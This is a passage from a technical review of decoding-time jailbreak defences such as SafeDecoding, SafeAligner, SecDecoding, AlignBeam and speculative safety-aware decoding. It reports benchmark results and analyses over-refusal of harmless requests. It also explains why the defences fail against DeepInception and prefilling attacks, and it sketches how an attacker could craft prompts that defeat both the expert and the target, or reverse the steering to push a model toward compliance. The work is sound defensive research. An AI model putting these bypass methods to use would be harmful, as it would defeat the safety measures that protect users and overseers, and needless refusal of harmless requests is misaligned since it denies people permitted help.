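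### Results on five models

Xu and colleagues tested the method on five open models, all now obsolete, with about seven billion parameters each. They used six kinds of jailbreak prompt. For GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, they generated attack prompts for each model from 50 harmful AdvBench requests. For DeepInception, they used its ready-made template. SAP30 is a set of attack prompts produced by a partly automated procedure. For GPTFuzzer, they combined each of its 77 templates with two requests to make 154 prompts.

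The table gives attack success rates in per cent, without and with steering, as measured by the keyword judge. An asterisk marks results for prompts transferred from Llama 2.

| Target | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | SAP30 | GPTFuzzer templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100 → 4 | 88 → 0 | 88 → 4 | 100 → 0 | 83 → 9 | 40 → 5 |
| Llama 2 | 32 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 18 → 4 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
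| Guanaco | 98 → 18 | 98 → 10 | 72 → 6 | 100 → 2 | 80 → 16 | 59 → 4 |
| Falcon | 90* → 8 | 82 → 0 | 72 → 12 | 96 → 0 | 88 → 7 | 62 → 8 |
| Dolphin | 96 → 24* | 98 → 40* | 82 → 64* | 100 → 100 | 89 → 65 | 89 → 44 |

The improvement on Vicuna is far too large to be an artefact of the keyword judge. GPT-4's harm scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were between 3.62 and 4.92 without a defence and between 1.08 and 1.44 with steering. Small differences are less reliable because there were only 50 prompts. A rate of 4 per cent is two successful attacks, and even zero would be compatible with a true rate of about 6 per cent.

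Llama 2's row of zeros is weaker evidence for the defence than it appears, because the model already resisted most of these attacks. Before steering, only GCG produced answers with an average harm score above 1.2. With steering, Guanaco's attack success rates are low, but its harm scores remain between 1.42 and 2.54. In one failure that Xu and colleagues print, Guanaco apologises for being unable to write a layered science-fiction story about designing a weapon, then offers a general overview of how the characters might discuss it and begins writing that overview.

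The judge can also count harmless answers as successful attacks. On steered Falcon, plain AdvBench requests succeeded 18 per cent of the time, more often than any of the six jailbreaks. Their average harm score was only 1.32, so many of these "successes" were probably harmless answers that didn't contain a listed refusal phrase.

Xu and colleagues compared steering with six simpler defences. On Vicuna, the difference was clearest against the DeepInception attack, whose success rate none of the six got below 88 per cent. A filter that rejects improbable text stopped every GCG prompt, because GCG suffixes look like gibberish, while 4 per cent succeeded against steering. The filter stopped none of the other five attacks, whose prompts are readable. When an example of a refused request was added to the prompt, AutoDAN still succeeded 80 per cent of the time and GCG 70 per cent.

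The closest competing defence had the target check its own answer for harmful content. On Vicuna, this reduced the success rate of AutoDAN attacks to 4 per cent and of PAIR attacks to 12 per cent, with little loss of quality. On Llama 2 it was unusable, because the model flagged so many harmless answers that its MT-Bench score fell from 6.38 to 1.31.

Steering lowered scores much less on such tasks. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 on Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 on Llama 2. On the 800 instructions from Just-Eval, helpfulness and depth ratings fell by about 4 to 5 per cent on both models, while Vicuna's ratings for clarity and factual accuracy rose slightly. These are good results for ordinary requests, but neither benchmark concentrates on the requests that the formula gives most reason to worry about, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous, like the one about killing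 a process.

Steering raised the average time per generated token by 3 per cent on Llama 2 and 7 per cent on Vicuna, in a test that mixed harmful prompts from each attack with 20 harmless ones. The self-check raised it by 45 per cent on Llama 2 and 18 per cent on Vicuna, and having GPT-3.5 paraphrase the prompt first roughly doubled it. Steering adds little time because the expert reads the prompt but then helps choose only two tokens.

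### Varying α and c

Xu and colleagues varied α, c and the number of steered tokens on Vicuna. Raising any of the three lowered the attack success rate and the harm score up to a point (3 for α), after which little changed.

The formula explains why. Dividing all scores by α doesn't alter their order, and gives

P(x)/α = p_expert(x) − (1 − 1/α) p_target(x)

The factor multiplying the target's probability is 0 at α = 1, 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.67 at α = 3, and it never exceeds 1 however large α becomes. The default setting therefore produces most of the possible change in the ranking.

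A much smaller α would have been enough in the worked jailbreak. The scores of "Sure" and "I" are equal when 0.80 − 0.75α = 0.10 + 0.50α, so "I" scores higher once α exceeds about 0.56. The larger default covers prompts on which the expert is less certain. If the expert had given "Sure" 0.65 and "I" 0.22, as it did for the Linux question, "I" would score higher only once α exceeded about 2.6. A developer who lowers α below that to avoid refusing harmless questions would also let through jailbreaks with the same probabilities.

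The results level off when c reaches 7, so the default of 5 is slightly below the range in which Xu and colleagues call the method insensitive to c. A larger c makes the system search further down both lists, so a refusal opening is more likely to become a candidate, presumably for harmless requests too. The ablation measures only attacks, so it cannot show how many needless refusals a c of 7 would cause, and the plateau alone is not a reason to choose higher values.

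### Why steering fails on Dolphin

Steering worked well except on Dolphin, the uncensored model. All the DeepInception prompts still succeeded with steering, and the average harm score of the answers rose from 3.04 to 3.60. Prompts from SAP30 succeeded 65 per cent of the time, and the GPTFuzzer templates succeeded 44 per cent of the time.

The larger falls for GCG and AutoDAN are hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues mark the steered results for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR as transferred from Llama 2, but they don't mark the undefended results this way. If the two sets of results come from different prompts, part of the fall may be due to weaker attacks.

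The SafeDecoding paper describes the method as effective even on Dolphin and doesn't explain the DeepInception result. The shortlist may be the reason. Dolphin's makers trained it to comply, so refusal openings probably rank much lower in its token distribution than in Vicuna's. A DeepInception prompt asks for a story, which can begin naturally in many ways. If five of these openings rank higher in both models' lists than "I" or "Sorry" ranks in the target's, the refusal never becomes a candidate, even if the expert strongly prefers it. The shortlist would then keep the expert from making the target refuse the jailbreak, as it does with a request for a computer program.

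A refusal's rank is what matters, and its low probability would not be an obstacle in itself. In step 3, a low probability even helps slightly, because the formula subtracts the target's probability.

The expert may also be the cause, because one trained on refusals that Dolphin gave only under instruction may still comply when the request comes inside a story. Xu and colleagues don't report how Dolphin's expert performs alone, so both explanations remain possible. Printing both models' ranked lists for the first token of a DeepInception answer would mostly show which is right. If "I" is high on the expert's list but missing from the shortlist of candidates, the shortlist is the cause.

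A third possibility is that the steered answers opened with a refusal and then complied, as on Guanaco. This is unlikely, because the keyword judge counted any answer containing "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" as a failed attack, and it found none. It could still have missed an opening such as "I am" if Dolphin continued it into something other than a refusal.

Steering did lower the average harm score on the plain harmful requests from AdvBench, from 3.44 to 1.84, so Dolphin's expert had some influence that it lost when the request was part of a story.

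### Prompts written for an undefended target

None of these attacks was adaptive. The GCG suffix search, for example, used only the target, so the fall from 100 to 4 per cent on Vicuna shows that suffixes that override the target's refusals mostly fail to override the expert's. It doesn't show how hard it would be to find a suffix that overrides both.

Under the formula, "Sure" survives only if the attacker's prompt raises its probability in the expert to more than two-thirds of its probability in the target. The same must hold for its lead over the refusal openings. The expert is the target with a small set of added weights, so an attacker who has both can search for a prompt that works against them together. An attacker could also look for a prompt that leads the target to comply after the steered tokens, even if they form an opening such as "I am".

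Xu and colleagues expect new attacks of this kind and suggest choosing α and the number of steered tokens at random for each answer. Varying the number of steered tokens would make it harder for attackers to plan for when the target model takes over, but varying α would do little against a prompt that works equally well on both models, because α multiplies the difference between their probabilities, which is then zero.

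## Steering with small or separately trained experts

SafeDecoding's expert is a fine-tuned copy of its target, so it needs far more memory and compute when the target has 70 billion parameters than when it has seven billion. At two bytes per parameter, the larger target fills about 140 gigabytes of memory, and a full copy fills as much again. Operators can avoid the second copy by storing LoRA's added weights separately, but the large model still has to run twice for every steered token. Developers also need a new expert for each target, and probably another whenever they update the target. Later methods use experts that are much smaller than the target, or that work with several targets.

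### Adding the difference between two small models

The idea is older than its use against jailbreaks. DExperts, a method from 2021, made a language model's text less toxic with the help of two other models, an expert fine-tuned on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic text. Proxy tuning, from 2024, used a small tuned model and its untuned version to give a larger model roughly the effect of the same tuning, without changing the larger model's weights. Both methods work on the scores that go into the softmax:

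f_new(x) = f_target(x) + α(f_tuned(x) − f_untuned(x))

In DExperts, the anti-expert takes the place of the untuned model. Because the softmax turns sums of scores into products of probabilities, the rule is equivalent to

P(x) ∝ p_target(x) × (p_tuned(x) / p_untuned(x))^α

A token gains probability in the target if tuning made it more likely in the small model. If the small model is bad at programming, its tuned version will be about equally bad, so this weakness largely cancels out.

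Suppose a jailbroken target gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80 and "I" 0.10. A small untuned model gives them 0.70 and 0.10, and its safety-tuned copy gives them 0.28 and 0.40. With α = 1, "Sure" scores 0.80 × 0.4 = 0.32 and "I" scores 0.10 × 4 = 0.40, so the answer begins with "I". Scores can't be negative, which avoids one of the problems with SafeDecoding's rule. The drawback is that the ratio doesn't reflect how rare a token is. If tuning raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the rule multiplies the target's probability for it by 100.

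### SafeAligner's sentinel and intruder

In *SafeAligner*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied the DExperts arrangement to jailbreaks. They collected 1,171 harmful queries from six public datasets and had GPT-4 write a safe answer to each. They generated the harmful answers with a version of Llama-3-8B whose safety training they had undone by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples. Six people then checked the answers in pairs and kept 628 queries, each with one safe and one harmful answer. The safe answers average about 20 tokens and the harmful ones about 200.

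Fine-tuning on the safe answers produces the sentinel model, and fine-tuning on the harmful ones produces the intruder model. The score for each token is

P(x) = (1 − α) p_target(x) + α(p_sentinel(x) − p_intruder(x))

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. SafeDecoding's rule, rearranged, is (1 − α) p_target + α p_expert, so the two formulas differ only in the intruder's term. They behave differently because of the values of α. The table uses SafeDecoding's default and the value of 0.6 from SafeAligner's tests of model size.

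| | SafeDecoding, α = 3 | SafeAligner, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the target | −2 | 0.4 |
| Weight of the expert or sentinel | 3 | 0.6 |
| Weight of the intruder | No intruder | −0.6 |
| Candidates | Five or six tokens that both models rank highly | The whole vocabulary |
| Last step | Divide by the sum | Softmax |

SafeDecoding subtracts the target's own probabilities, so a jailbroken target fills the role of the intruder. SafeAligner subtracts the probabilities of a separate intruder model and gives the target a positive weight. If the intruder had the same distribution as the target, SafeAligner's score would be 0.6 p_sentinel − 0.2 p_target, which ranks tokens exactly as SafeDecoding would with α = 1.5, a milder setting than SafeDecoding's default. In the earlier Linux example, where the word "kill" made the expert only slightly more likely to refuse, this setting would still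 rank "Sure" first. An intruder that complies more readily than the target lowers the score of "Sure" further, ideally only when the request is harmful.

SafeAligner has no shortlist of shared tokens, so the sentinel can learn from GPT-4's refusals without the problem that led Xu and colleagues to require the target's own wording. Without a shortlist, the candidates can also include words the target would be unlikely to use.

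The softmax is a weakness in the published rule. Huang and colleagues include it so that the method works with any sampling strategy, but they apply it to scores between −1 and 1. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token with the highest possible score of 1 would have a probability of about one in 37,000 if the others scored zero, so plain sampling would produce gibberish. Greedy decoding, the default in the experiments, is unaffected because the softmax doesn't change the order of the tokens.

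### SafeAligner's results

Huang and colleagues tested three target models, all now obsolete, against hand-written templates, DeepInception, translations into nine languages, ciphers and AutoDAN, with 50 prompts for each. GPT-4 rated the safety of the answers from 1 to 5, where 5 is completely safe. It also rated answers to the ordinary questions in MT-Bench on five qualities, such as helpfulness and clarity. The last two columns give the averages of those ratings.

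| Target | Safety, no defence | Safety, SafeAligner | Quality, no defence | Quality, SafeAligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.37 | 4.92 | 4.24 | 4.26 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1.83 | 4.24 | 3.79 | 3.76 |
| Phi-3-small | 3.15 | 4.82 | 4.21 | 4.02 |

The Qwen1.5 results are the most informative because Llama 3 already resisted most of the attacks. A reminder in the prompt to answer responsibly raised Llama 3's score to a perfect 5.00, but Qwen1.5's only to 2.14. SafeAligner raised Qwen1.5's score on AutoDAN from 1.20 to 4.92, but its scores reached only 2.96 on ciphers and 3.50 on translated prompts. Both training sets consist of harmful queries and answers in ordinary language, so the sentinel and the intruder may have differed less on encoded text.

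Like SafeDecoding's expert, the sentinel was too cautious to answer users itself. Across four sizes of Qwen1.5, its average quality rating was 30 to 46 per cent below the original model's.

In the main experiments, the sentinel and the intruder were each as large as the target, so the system had to hold three large models in memory instead of two. Huang and colleagues tried smaller pairs only within the Qwen1.5 family. With a sentinel and an intruder of half a billion parameters each, safety scores rose by more than 25 per cent on every target from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and by nearly 60 per cent on the 1.8-billion model. Larger pairs generally protected the 7-billion target better, though not under every attack. A higher α made all the targets safer but less capable, and the smaller targets lost quality at lower values of α. The researchers suggest values between 0.4 and 0.6.

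### The risk of keeping an intruder

An operator who uses SafeAligner has to store a model trained to comply with harmful requests. In the default set-up this model is as large as the target, and anyone who steals it gets a model without safety training. The 628 harmful answers are also a hazard.

This adds little risk if the target's weights are public, because anyone can undo the safety training with about 100 examples, as Huang and colleagues did to produce their data. But if a company keeps its weights private, the intruder could be the most dangerous file in its system.

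Making the intruder small gives limited protection against misuse. A model with half a billion parameters knows little about building weapons, but an attacker can use it to steer a more capable target towards compliance by reversing the sign of α(p_sentinel − p_intruder), provided that the attacker can read and change the target's token probabilities. Earlier researchers have used unsafe small models to influence larger ones in this way, and *SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as an inspiration for its defence.

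Huang and colleagues suggest replacing the two trained models with a safe and a harmful system prompt. That would leave no harmful weights to steal, but they didn't test it. SecDecoding avoids using a harmful model by subtracting an ordinary untuned model instead.

### SecDecoding's signal for each token

SecDecoding uses a small base model and a copy of it fine-tuned for safety. For Qwen2 targets with 7 and 72 billion parameters, the base model has 1.5 billion, so the pair adds about four per cent to the parameters of the larger target. Wang and colleagues trained the copy on the same 36 harmful queries as SafeDecoding's expert, plus 18 harmless questions. A "highly safe" model wrote the refusals, and the small model answered the harmless questions so that fine-tuning would change its ordinary distribution as little as possible.

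A preliminary experiment suggested that such a small expert could be useful even if it often fails. The researchers fine-tuned three models for safety and found that, even on jailbreak prompts that still worked afterwards, tuning had increased the probability of refusal words among the first five tokens. The difference between the token distributions before and after tuning can therefore help identify a jailbreak even when the expert's text doesn't refuse it.

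SecDecoding adds this difference to the target's scores with the rule used in proxy tuning, but recalculates α for every token:

αₜ = α_base × (1 − exp(−βd)) × exp(−γ(t − 1))

Here t is the token's position in the answer, and d measures how much the two small models differ in the probabilities they give to refusal words. The system starts with a fixed list of words typical of refusals, keeps those to which either small model gives more than a minimum probability, and sums the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. The settings are α_base = 10, β = 10 and γ = 0.05. When the two models give these words similar probabilities, d is near zero and the steering barely changes the target's output.

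The strength αₜ rises quickly with the divergence d. For the first token, αₜ is about 1 when d is 0.01, 6.3 when d is 0.1, and almost 10 when d is 1. At full strength, steering multiplies a token's weight in the target by about 1,000 (2¹⁰) if safety tuning made that token twice as likely.

Small disagreements between the two small models on harmless prompts can therefore change the target's output a great deal. Suppose the base model has the target's probabilities from the earlier Linux example, and its tuned copy has those of the expert that leaned slightly toward refusal. Tuning then raises the probability of "I" from 0.10 to 0.22 and of "Sorry" from 0.04 to 0.07, so d is 0.15 and αₜ is about 7.8. The target's probability for "I" rises from 10 to about 93 per cent, and "Sure" falls below one per cent. Protecting harmless users depends on keeping the two small models very close on their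 requests, and the training set contains only 18 harmless examples to teach that.

### SecDecoding's results and cost

The table gives the average attack success rate over seven attacks, by the keyword judge.

| Target | No defence | SecDecoding | Highest rate for a single attack with SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 1% | 4% (translated prompts) |
| Qwen2-72B, uncensored | 88% | 8% | 28% (DeepInception) |
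| Llama3-8B, uncensored | 63% | 3% | 8% (PAIR) |
| Llama3-70B, uncensored | 90% | 12% | 26% (ReNeLLM) |

ReNeLLM has a language model rewrite a harmful request and place it inside another task. Wang and colleagues used uncensored versions of the Llama 3 models because the originals resisted too many attacks for steering to show much effect. They attacked the 72-billion-parameter model with prompts transferred from other models, and none of their attacks was designed to target the steered system.

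On the uncensored Qwen2, SecDecoding reduced DeepInception's success rate from 100 to 28 per cent. SafeDecoding had failed to stop the same attack on another model in the Dolphin series. This fits the suspicion that SafeDecoding's shortlist had excluded the refusal openings, since SecDecoding has no shortlist and can raise the probability of a token that the target ranks very low. But the models, experts and steering strengths all differ, so the comparison doesn't settle the question. The Qwen2 results also include no harm score to check the keyword judge.

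Qwen2-7B's performance on ordinary tasks barely changed, with its average Just-Eval rating going from 4.34 to 4.32 out of 5. Llama3-8B's helpfulness fell from 4.37 to 4.07, and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 51.9 to 43.2. Both models' scores on the MMLU knowledge test changed by less than one point, but these scores provide little evidence about over-refusal, because a model's answer is taken to be whichever of the given options it assigns the highest probability, so it cannot refuse.

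SecDecoding needs less memory than a full-sized expert, but it slowed generation from 3.7 to 2.5 tokens per second on Qwen2-72B and from 7.2 to 2.3 on Llama3-70B. Wang and colleagues recover the loss with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. The small expert is already running, so it can write the drafts. This raises the speed to 5.6 tokens per second on Qwen2-72B and 7.2 on Llama3-70B.

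The paper describes the first result as a 1.5-fold speedup, but the comparison is with an undefended target that doesn't use speculative decoding. With its own drafting model, the undefended target would be faster too. The printed algorithm for the fast version adds differences between probabilities, whereas the main method adds differences between scores, so implementers would need to check that the fast version still refuses as reliably as the slow one.

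### Why the vocabularies must match

All these rules combine two or more lists of numbers entry by entry, so entry 5,000 must stand for the same token in every list. Models from different families usually number their tokens differently and split text differently, so "cannot" may be one token in one model and two in another. SafeAligner therefore needs a sentinel and an intruder from the target's own family. A company whose target is built on Llama can't simply use a small Qwen model for either role.

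SafeDecoding's universal expert steered Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco about as well as their own experts did. On Vicuna, switching to the universal expert lowered GCG's success rate from 4 per cent to zero but raised DeepInception's from zero to 2 per cent. Guanaco did slightly worse on three of four attacks, with DeepInception's success rate rising from 2 to 6 per cent. These are differences of only one or two prompts. The experiment shows that developers can reuse an expert without retraining it, but not that an expert can steer a model with a different vocabulary, because all three targets descend from the Llama family and share its vocabulary.

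Wang and colleagues tested a small Llama 3 pair steering Qwen2, which uses a different tokenizer. They turned each Llama token back into text, split the text into Qwen tokens, and divided the original token's probability among them. None of the same seven attacks succeeded more than 10 per cent of the time on the 7-billion-parameter target or 15 per cent on the 72-billion one. The researchers warn that if the small models prefer a different refusal from the target's, steering can lower the probability of both refusals, and a harmful opening may become more likely than either.

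### AlignBeam's translation between vocabularies

AlignBeam (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, June 2026) uses this kind of translation as its central step. It is meant for models fine-tuned for fields such as medicine or finance, which often lose some of their safety training as a result. The expert is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general chat model that needs no further training. The system builds an answer as follows.

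1. Take the small model's 50 most likely next tokens, turn each into text, and split that text into the target's tokens.
2. If the result is a single target token, give it the score α p_small + (1 − α) p_target, with α = 0.5. By default, drop any token that splits into several. This affects about 12 per cent of tokens when the models come from different families.
3. Start three separate answers with the three highest-scoring tokens, and extend each with five more tokens chosen by the same rule.
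4. Let the target finish all three answers alone. A judge, which is another copy of the small Qwen model, rates each for harm from 1 to 5, and the system returns the safest.

With α = 0.5, the score is a plain average, which is much weaker than SafeDecoding's rule. In the earlier jailbreak example, "Sure" would average 0.43 and "I" 0.35, so greedy decoding would still produce a compliant answer. AlignBeam starts one answer with each word, so the judge can choose a refusal.

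In practice the judge contributed less than this suggests. When Chawla and colleagues removed it in a test with Llama-3.1-8B and returned the highest-scoring answer, refusals rose from 94.4 to 97.9 per cent on AdvBench and from 40.0 to 46.4 per cent on XSTest. They conclude that the judge mainly prevents needless refusals, but XSTest contains both harmless and harmful questions, so some of the additional refusals may have been correct.

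### What AlignBeam achieves

Across five target models with seven or eight billion parameters, AlignBeam raised the average refusal rate from 38.1 to 91.5 per cent on AdvBench and from 25.9 to 76.4 per cent on HarmBench's standard requests. Chawla and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of 22 phrases, so the measured rate depends heavily on the small model's wording. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replaced the small Qwen, only 7.1 per cent of answers to AdvBench requests contained a listed phrase, but a separate judge rated 99.6 per cent of all the answers harmless.

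The next table compares percentage refusal rates on Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns are for harmless requests, so lower is better. Llama Guard is a classifier used here to filter prompts.

| Defence | HarmBench | AdvBench | OR-Bench-Hard | JailbreakBench, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 17.5 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Fixed refusal opening | 82.0 | 97.7 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama Guard | 98.2 | 99.4 | 34.5 | 38.0 |
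| AlignBeam | 79.6 | 94.4 | 22.3 | 26.0 |

The system begins every answer with the fixed opening "I cannot comply with that request because", and the target continues from there. This does about as well as AlignBeam and needs no second model. The rates presumably leave out the opening, since otherwise every answer would count as a refusal. Users with harmless questions would still see the opening, which is a good reason to prefer steering.

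AlignBeam takes 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as the undefended target, mostly because the target completes three answers. The fixed opening takes 2.4 to 3.2 times as long. A version of AlignBeam with one answer and no judge takes about twice as long as the undefended target and keeps roughly 80 per cent of the safety gain. Chawla and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics and medical questions, also with a single answer and with a more permissive prompt for the small model. Accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points on each, but these figures don't cover the slower version that produced the safety results.

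The same small model also steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama, raising its refusals of AdvBench requests from 16.4 to 87.3 per cent and of harmless OR-Bench requests from 8.2 to 30.2 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B refused 62.8 per cent of the harmless OR-Bench requests when steered by a half-billion-parameter model, compared with 41.1 per cent when steered by a seven-billion-parameter one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this difference to how well the steering model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, not to its size, but the two models differ in both.

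In another test with that half-billion-parameter model, a judge rated 80.2 per cent of answers to HarmBench requests harmless under AlignBeam, 62.3 per cent under proxy tuning and 47.3 per cent without steering.

Most of these gains are on plainly worded harmful requests. On the jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, AlignBeam raised the average refusal rate only from 19.5 to 21.0 per cent. Chawla and colleagues explain that such prompts can bring out harmful content after the first six tokens, when the target generates text alone. This probably isn't the whole reason, because AlignBeam reduced the share of harmless answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has its own safety training, from 62.2 to 52.0 per cent on these prompts. The most likely explanation is that the small Qwen model failed to resist many of the jailbreaks and made the target more likely to comply. Wang and colleagues report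 the same limitation for SecDecoding, whose signal becomes weak or inconsistent when the small models fail to recognise a disguised request.

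## When the expert intervenes and for how long

SafeDecoding steers the first two tokens and leaves the rest of the answer to the target. This saves compute and protects the quality of harmless answers, but it relies on the target continuing in the direction those tokens set. Later methods keep the expert available for longer, or use it only when they detect signs of an attack.

### Why two tokens are often enough

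A model that has written "I cannot" usually goes on to refuse, because those words mostly precede refusals in its training text. Suppose, as an invented example, that a jailbroken target begins 10 per cent of its answers with a refusal, and 95 per cent of those continue as refusals. If steering makes every answer begin that way, the target will refuse about 95 per cent of the time without further steering.

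In an ablation on Vicuna, Xu and colleagues found that steering more tokens stops helping after a point. Each additional steered token also takes time and raises the chance that an over-cautious expert will spoil a harmless answer.

But in 31 of 250 answers, or 12 per cent, the model first refused and then complied. These answers may not all have been dangerous, since some may have been as vague as Guanaco's outline of a science-fiction story. Still, 12 per cent is higher than any attack success rate the keyword judge gave for steered Vicuna. Steering a fixed number of tokens can't prevent such reversals if they begin after the expert has stopped.

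The first token still matters in recent models. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) tried different first tokens on Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8, and sampled up to 100 continuations from each. Among prompts for which the top-ranked first token had produced no harmful answers, 53 per cent on Gemma 3, 68 per cent on Gemma 4 and 34 per cent on Qwen 3.8 had at least one of 100 first tokens that led to a harmful answer half the time or more. Some of those tokens may be very unlikely in normal use, but an attacker who can choose the opening can still use them.

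### Shallow safety alignment

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, for example "Sure, here are the steps", and lets the model continue. This is possible with open weights, or with a service that lets users supply the start of an answer. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, attribute the weakness to what Qi and colleagues had named shallow safety alignment: safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, express this as

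p_trained(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ≈ p_before(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) for t > T₀

where T₀ is the length of the opening that safety training affects. After that point, the model behaves much as it did before the training. This helps explain why a steered opening has so much influence, and also why a model can return to a harmful request after refusing it.

To test SafeDecoding against this attack, Wang and colleagues supplied the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful instructions. With 10 tokens, the attack succeeded 65 per cent of the time on Vicuna with steering and 68 per cent without. On Llama 2 7B, the rates were 34 per cent with steering and 33 per cent without. SafeDecoding's expert had learned to refuse at the start of an answer but not to stop partway through one.

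Developers can train an expert to break off a harmful answer that has already begun. Fang and colleagues follow Qi and colleagues' recipe, using 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal directly follows the instruction in half of the training cases, and follows the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, a number chosen at random, in the other half. The loss gives these refusals a weight of 0.2 and ordinary helpful answers a weight of 0.8. When the resulting expert answered alone, it reduced the success rate of 10-token prefilling on Llama-3-8B from 81.5 to 0.6 per cent.

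Such an expert may not need to steer for long. In one ablation, Fang and colleagues had it steer only the first two new tokens of every answer, and prefilling attacks succeeded 6 to 8 per cent of the time. Once the expert has interrupted the harmful answer, the target mostly continues the refusal.

The expert's effect also depends on the rule for combining its predictions with the target model's. In *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) gave SafeDecoding an expert trained to interrupt. The success rate of 10-token prefilling attacks fell from 30 to 6 per cent on Llama 2 7B but rose from 66 to 71 per cent on Vicuna. SafeDecoding's shortlist may have excluded the refusal words on Vicuna, as it may have on Dolphin. SafeThinker instead lets the expert bypass the shortlist when the two models strongly disagree.

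### Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) runs a small expert throughout the answer and uses its disagreement with the target as a warning. The expert is a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama that Wang and colleagues trained to interrupt harmful answers. It drafts three tokens at a time, as in speculative decoding, and the system picks each token by SafeDecoding's formula. If the chosen token differs from the drafted one, the system discards the rest of the draft.

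After every seven tokens, the system calculates the match ratio, which is the share of those tokens on which the draft and the final choice agreed. It begins with candidates from the intersection of the two models' top lists and, for Llama 2, a weak α of 0.3. If the match ratio falls below 0.6, it switches to the union of each model's ten most likely tokens and raises α to 0.8. The two models tend to agree more as an answer gets longer, so the threshold drops by 0.1 after each check that leaves the scheme unchanged. (The printed pseudocode reverses the two schemes, so implementers should follow the paper's text.)

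The earlier jailbreak example shows why the system needs the switch. With α = 0.3, "Sure" scores 0.80 + 0.3 × (0.05 − 0.80) = 0.58 and "I" scores 0.25, so the answer starts with "Sure". Suppose the draft matches only two of the first seven tokens, a ratio of 0.29. The system switches to the union and chooses the eighth token from these invented probabilities:

| Token | Target | Expert | Score with α = 0.3 | Score with α = 0.8 |
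|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| I | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The union makes "I" a candidate even though the target ranks it very low, and the higher α gives it the highest score. Both changes are necessary here, because another token would still score higher with α = 0.3.

The user therefore sees the start of a compliant answer before the refusal. Shen and colleagues show SSD beginning a harmful guide, stopping partway through the first step, and then repeating the same apology over and over. A delay of seven tokens does little harm if the attacker wants long instructions, but a short answer might already be complete by then.

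In Wang and colleagues' own tests, SSD reduced the success rate of 20-token prefilling from 34 to 6 per cent on Llama 2 7B and from 69 to 10 per cent on Vicuna. Against ordinary jailbreaks on Vicuna, SSD did worse than SafeDecoding. PAIR succeeded 18 per cent of the time against SSD and 4 per cent against SafeDecoding, while GCG succeeded 10 per cent of the time against SSD and never against SafeDecoding. On Llama 2 7B, SSD refused 20.8 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions, barely more than the undefended model's 20.0 per cent, while SafeDecoding refused 28.4 per cent.

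Disagreement can also mean that the small model is bad at the task. Ratings on Just-Eval fell by less than 4 per cent, but Llama 2 13B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 32.3 to 26.5. That score measures how closely the wording matches a reference solution, so it does not reliably show how many answers were right.

### The single-neuron method

Shen and colleagues add up disagreement over time instead of checking it every seven tokens. Their "neuron" is not part of either language model. It is a running total v, which the system updates at each token:

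I = ½ Σₓ |p_target(x) − p_expert(x)|

v ← (1 − 1/τ)v + I

The disagreement I lies between 0 and 1, and τ controls how slowly the total v fades. When v reaches a threshold, the expert steers only the current token and v resets.

In the earlier jailbreak example, I is 0.76 for the first token, which would trigger the expert at a threshold of 0.75 but not at 1.0. With a threshold of 1.0 and τ = 2, an equal disagreement on the second token would raise v to 1.14 and trigger the expert. For the harmless Linux question, I is 0.15. If it stayed at that level, v would approach 0.30 with τ = 2 and never trigger the expert at either threshold. Raising τ to 10 would let v approach 1.5, so a long harmless answer could eventually trigger the expert.

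A separate check sets the strength of the steering, α. Before answering, the target rates the prompt from 0 to 10 for severity, actionability, evasion and targeting. The overall risk is the severity score or, if higher, the average of severity and the mean of the two highest of the other three scores. If the risk is above 5, α is 0.9; otherwise it is 0.1. With α = 0.1, "Sure" would still outrank "I" in the jailbreak example, by 0.73 to 0.15. A jailbreak prompt that gets a low rating from the target therefore disables most of the defence, even if the running total registers the disagreement.

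Shen and colleagues found that their neuron worked much better than a moving average of the disagreement when both used a threshold of 1.0. This comparison isn't very informative, because an average of numbers between 0 and 1 can hardly reach 1, while a running total can. At a threshold of 0.5, the moving average let through no GCG attacks, 2 per cent of AutoDAN attacks and 14 per cent of PAIR attacks. The neuron let through 2 per cent of PAIR attacks.

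They also tested SafeDecoding, SSD and their own method with the same judge, so this is the most useful comparison of the three. The figures below are percentages. The last column is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the system answered.

| Target and defence | PAIR success | 20-token prefilling success | GSM8K correct | Look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, none | 76 | 67 | 21.5 | 79.2 |
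| Vicuna, SafeDecoding | 4 | 67 | 10.5 | 49.9 |
| Vicuna, SSD | 28 | 32 | 13.6 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna, single neuron | 6 | 4 | 17.8 | 65.0 |
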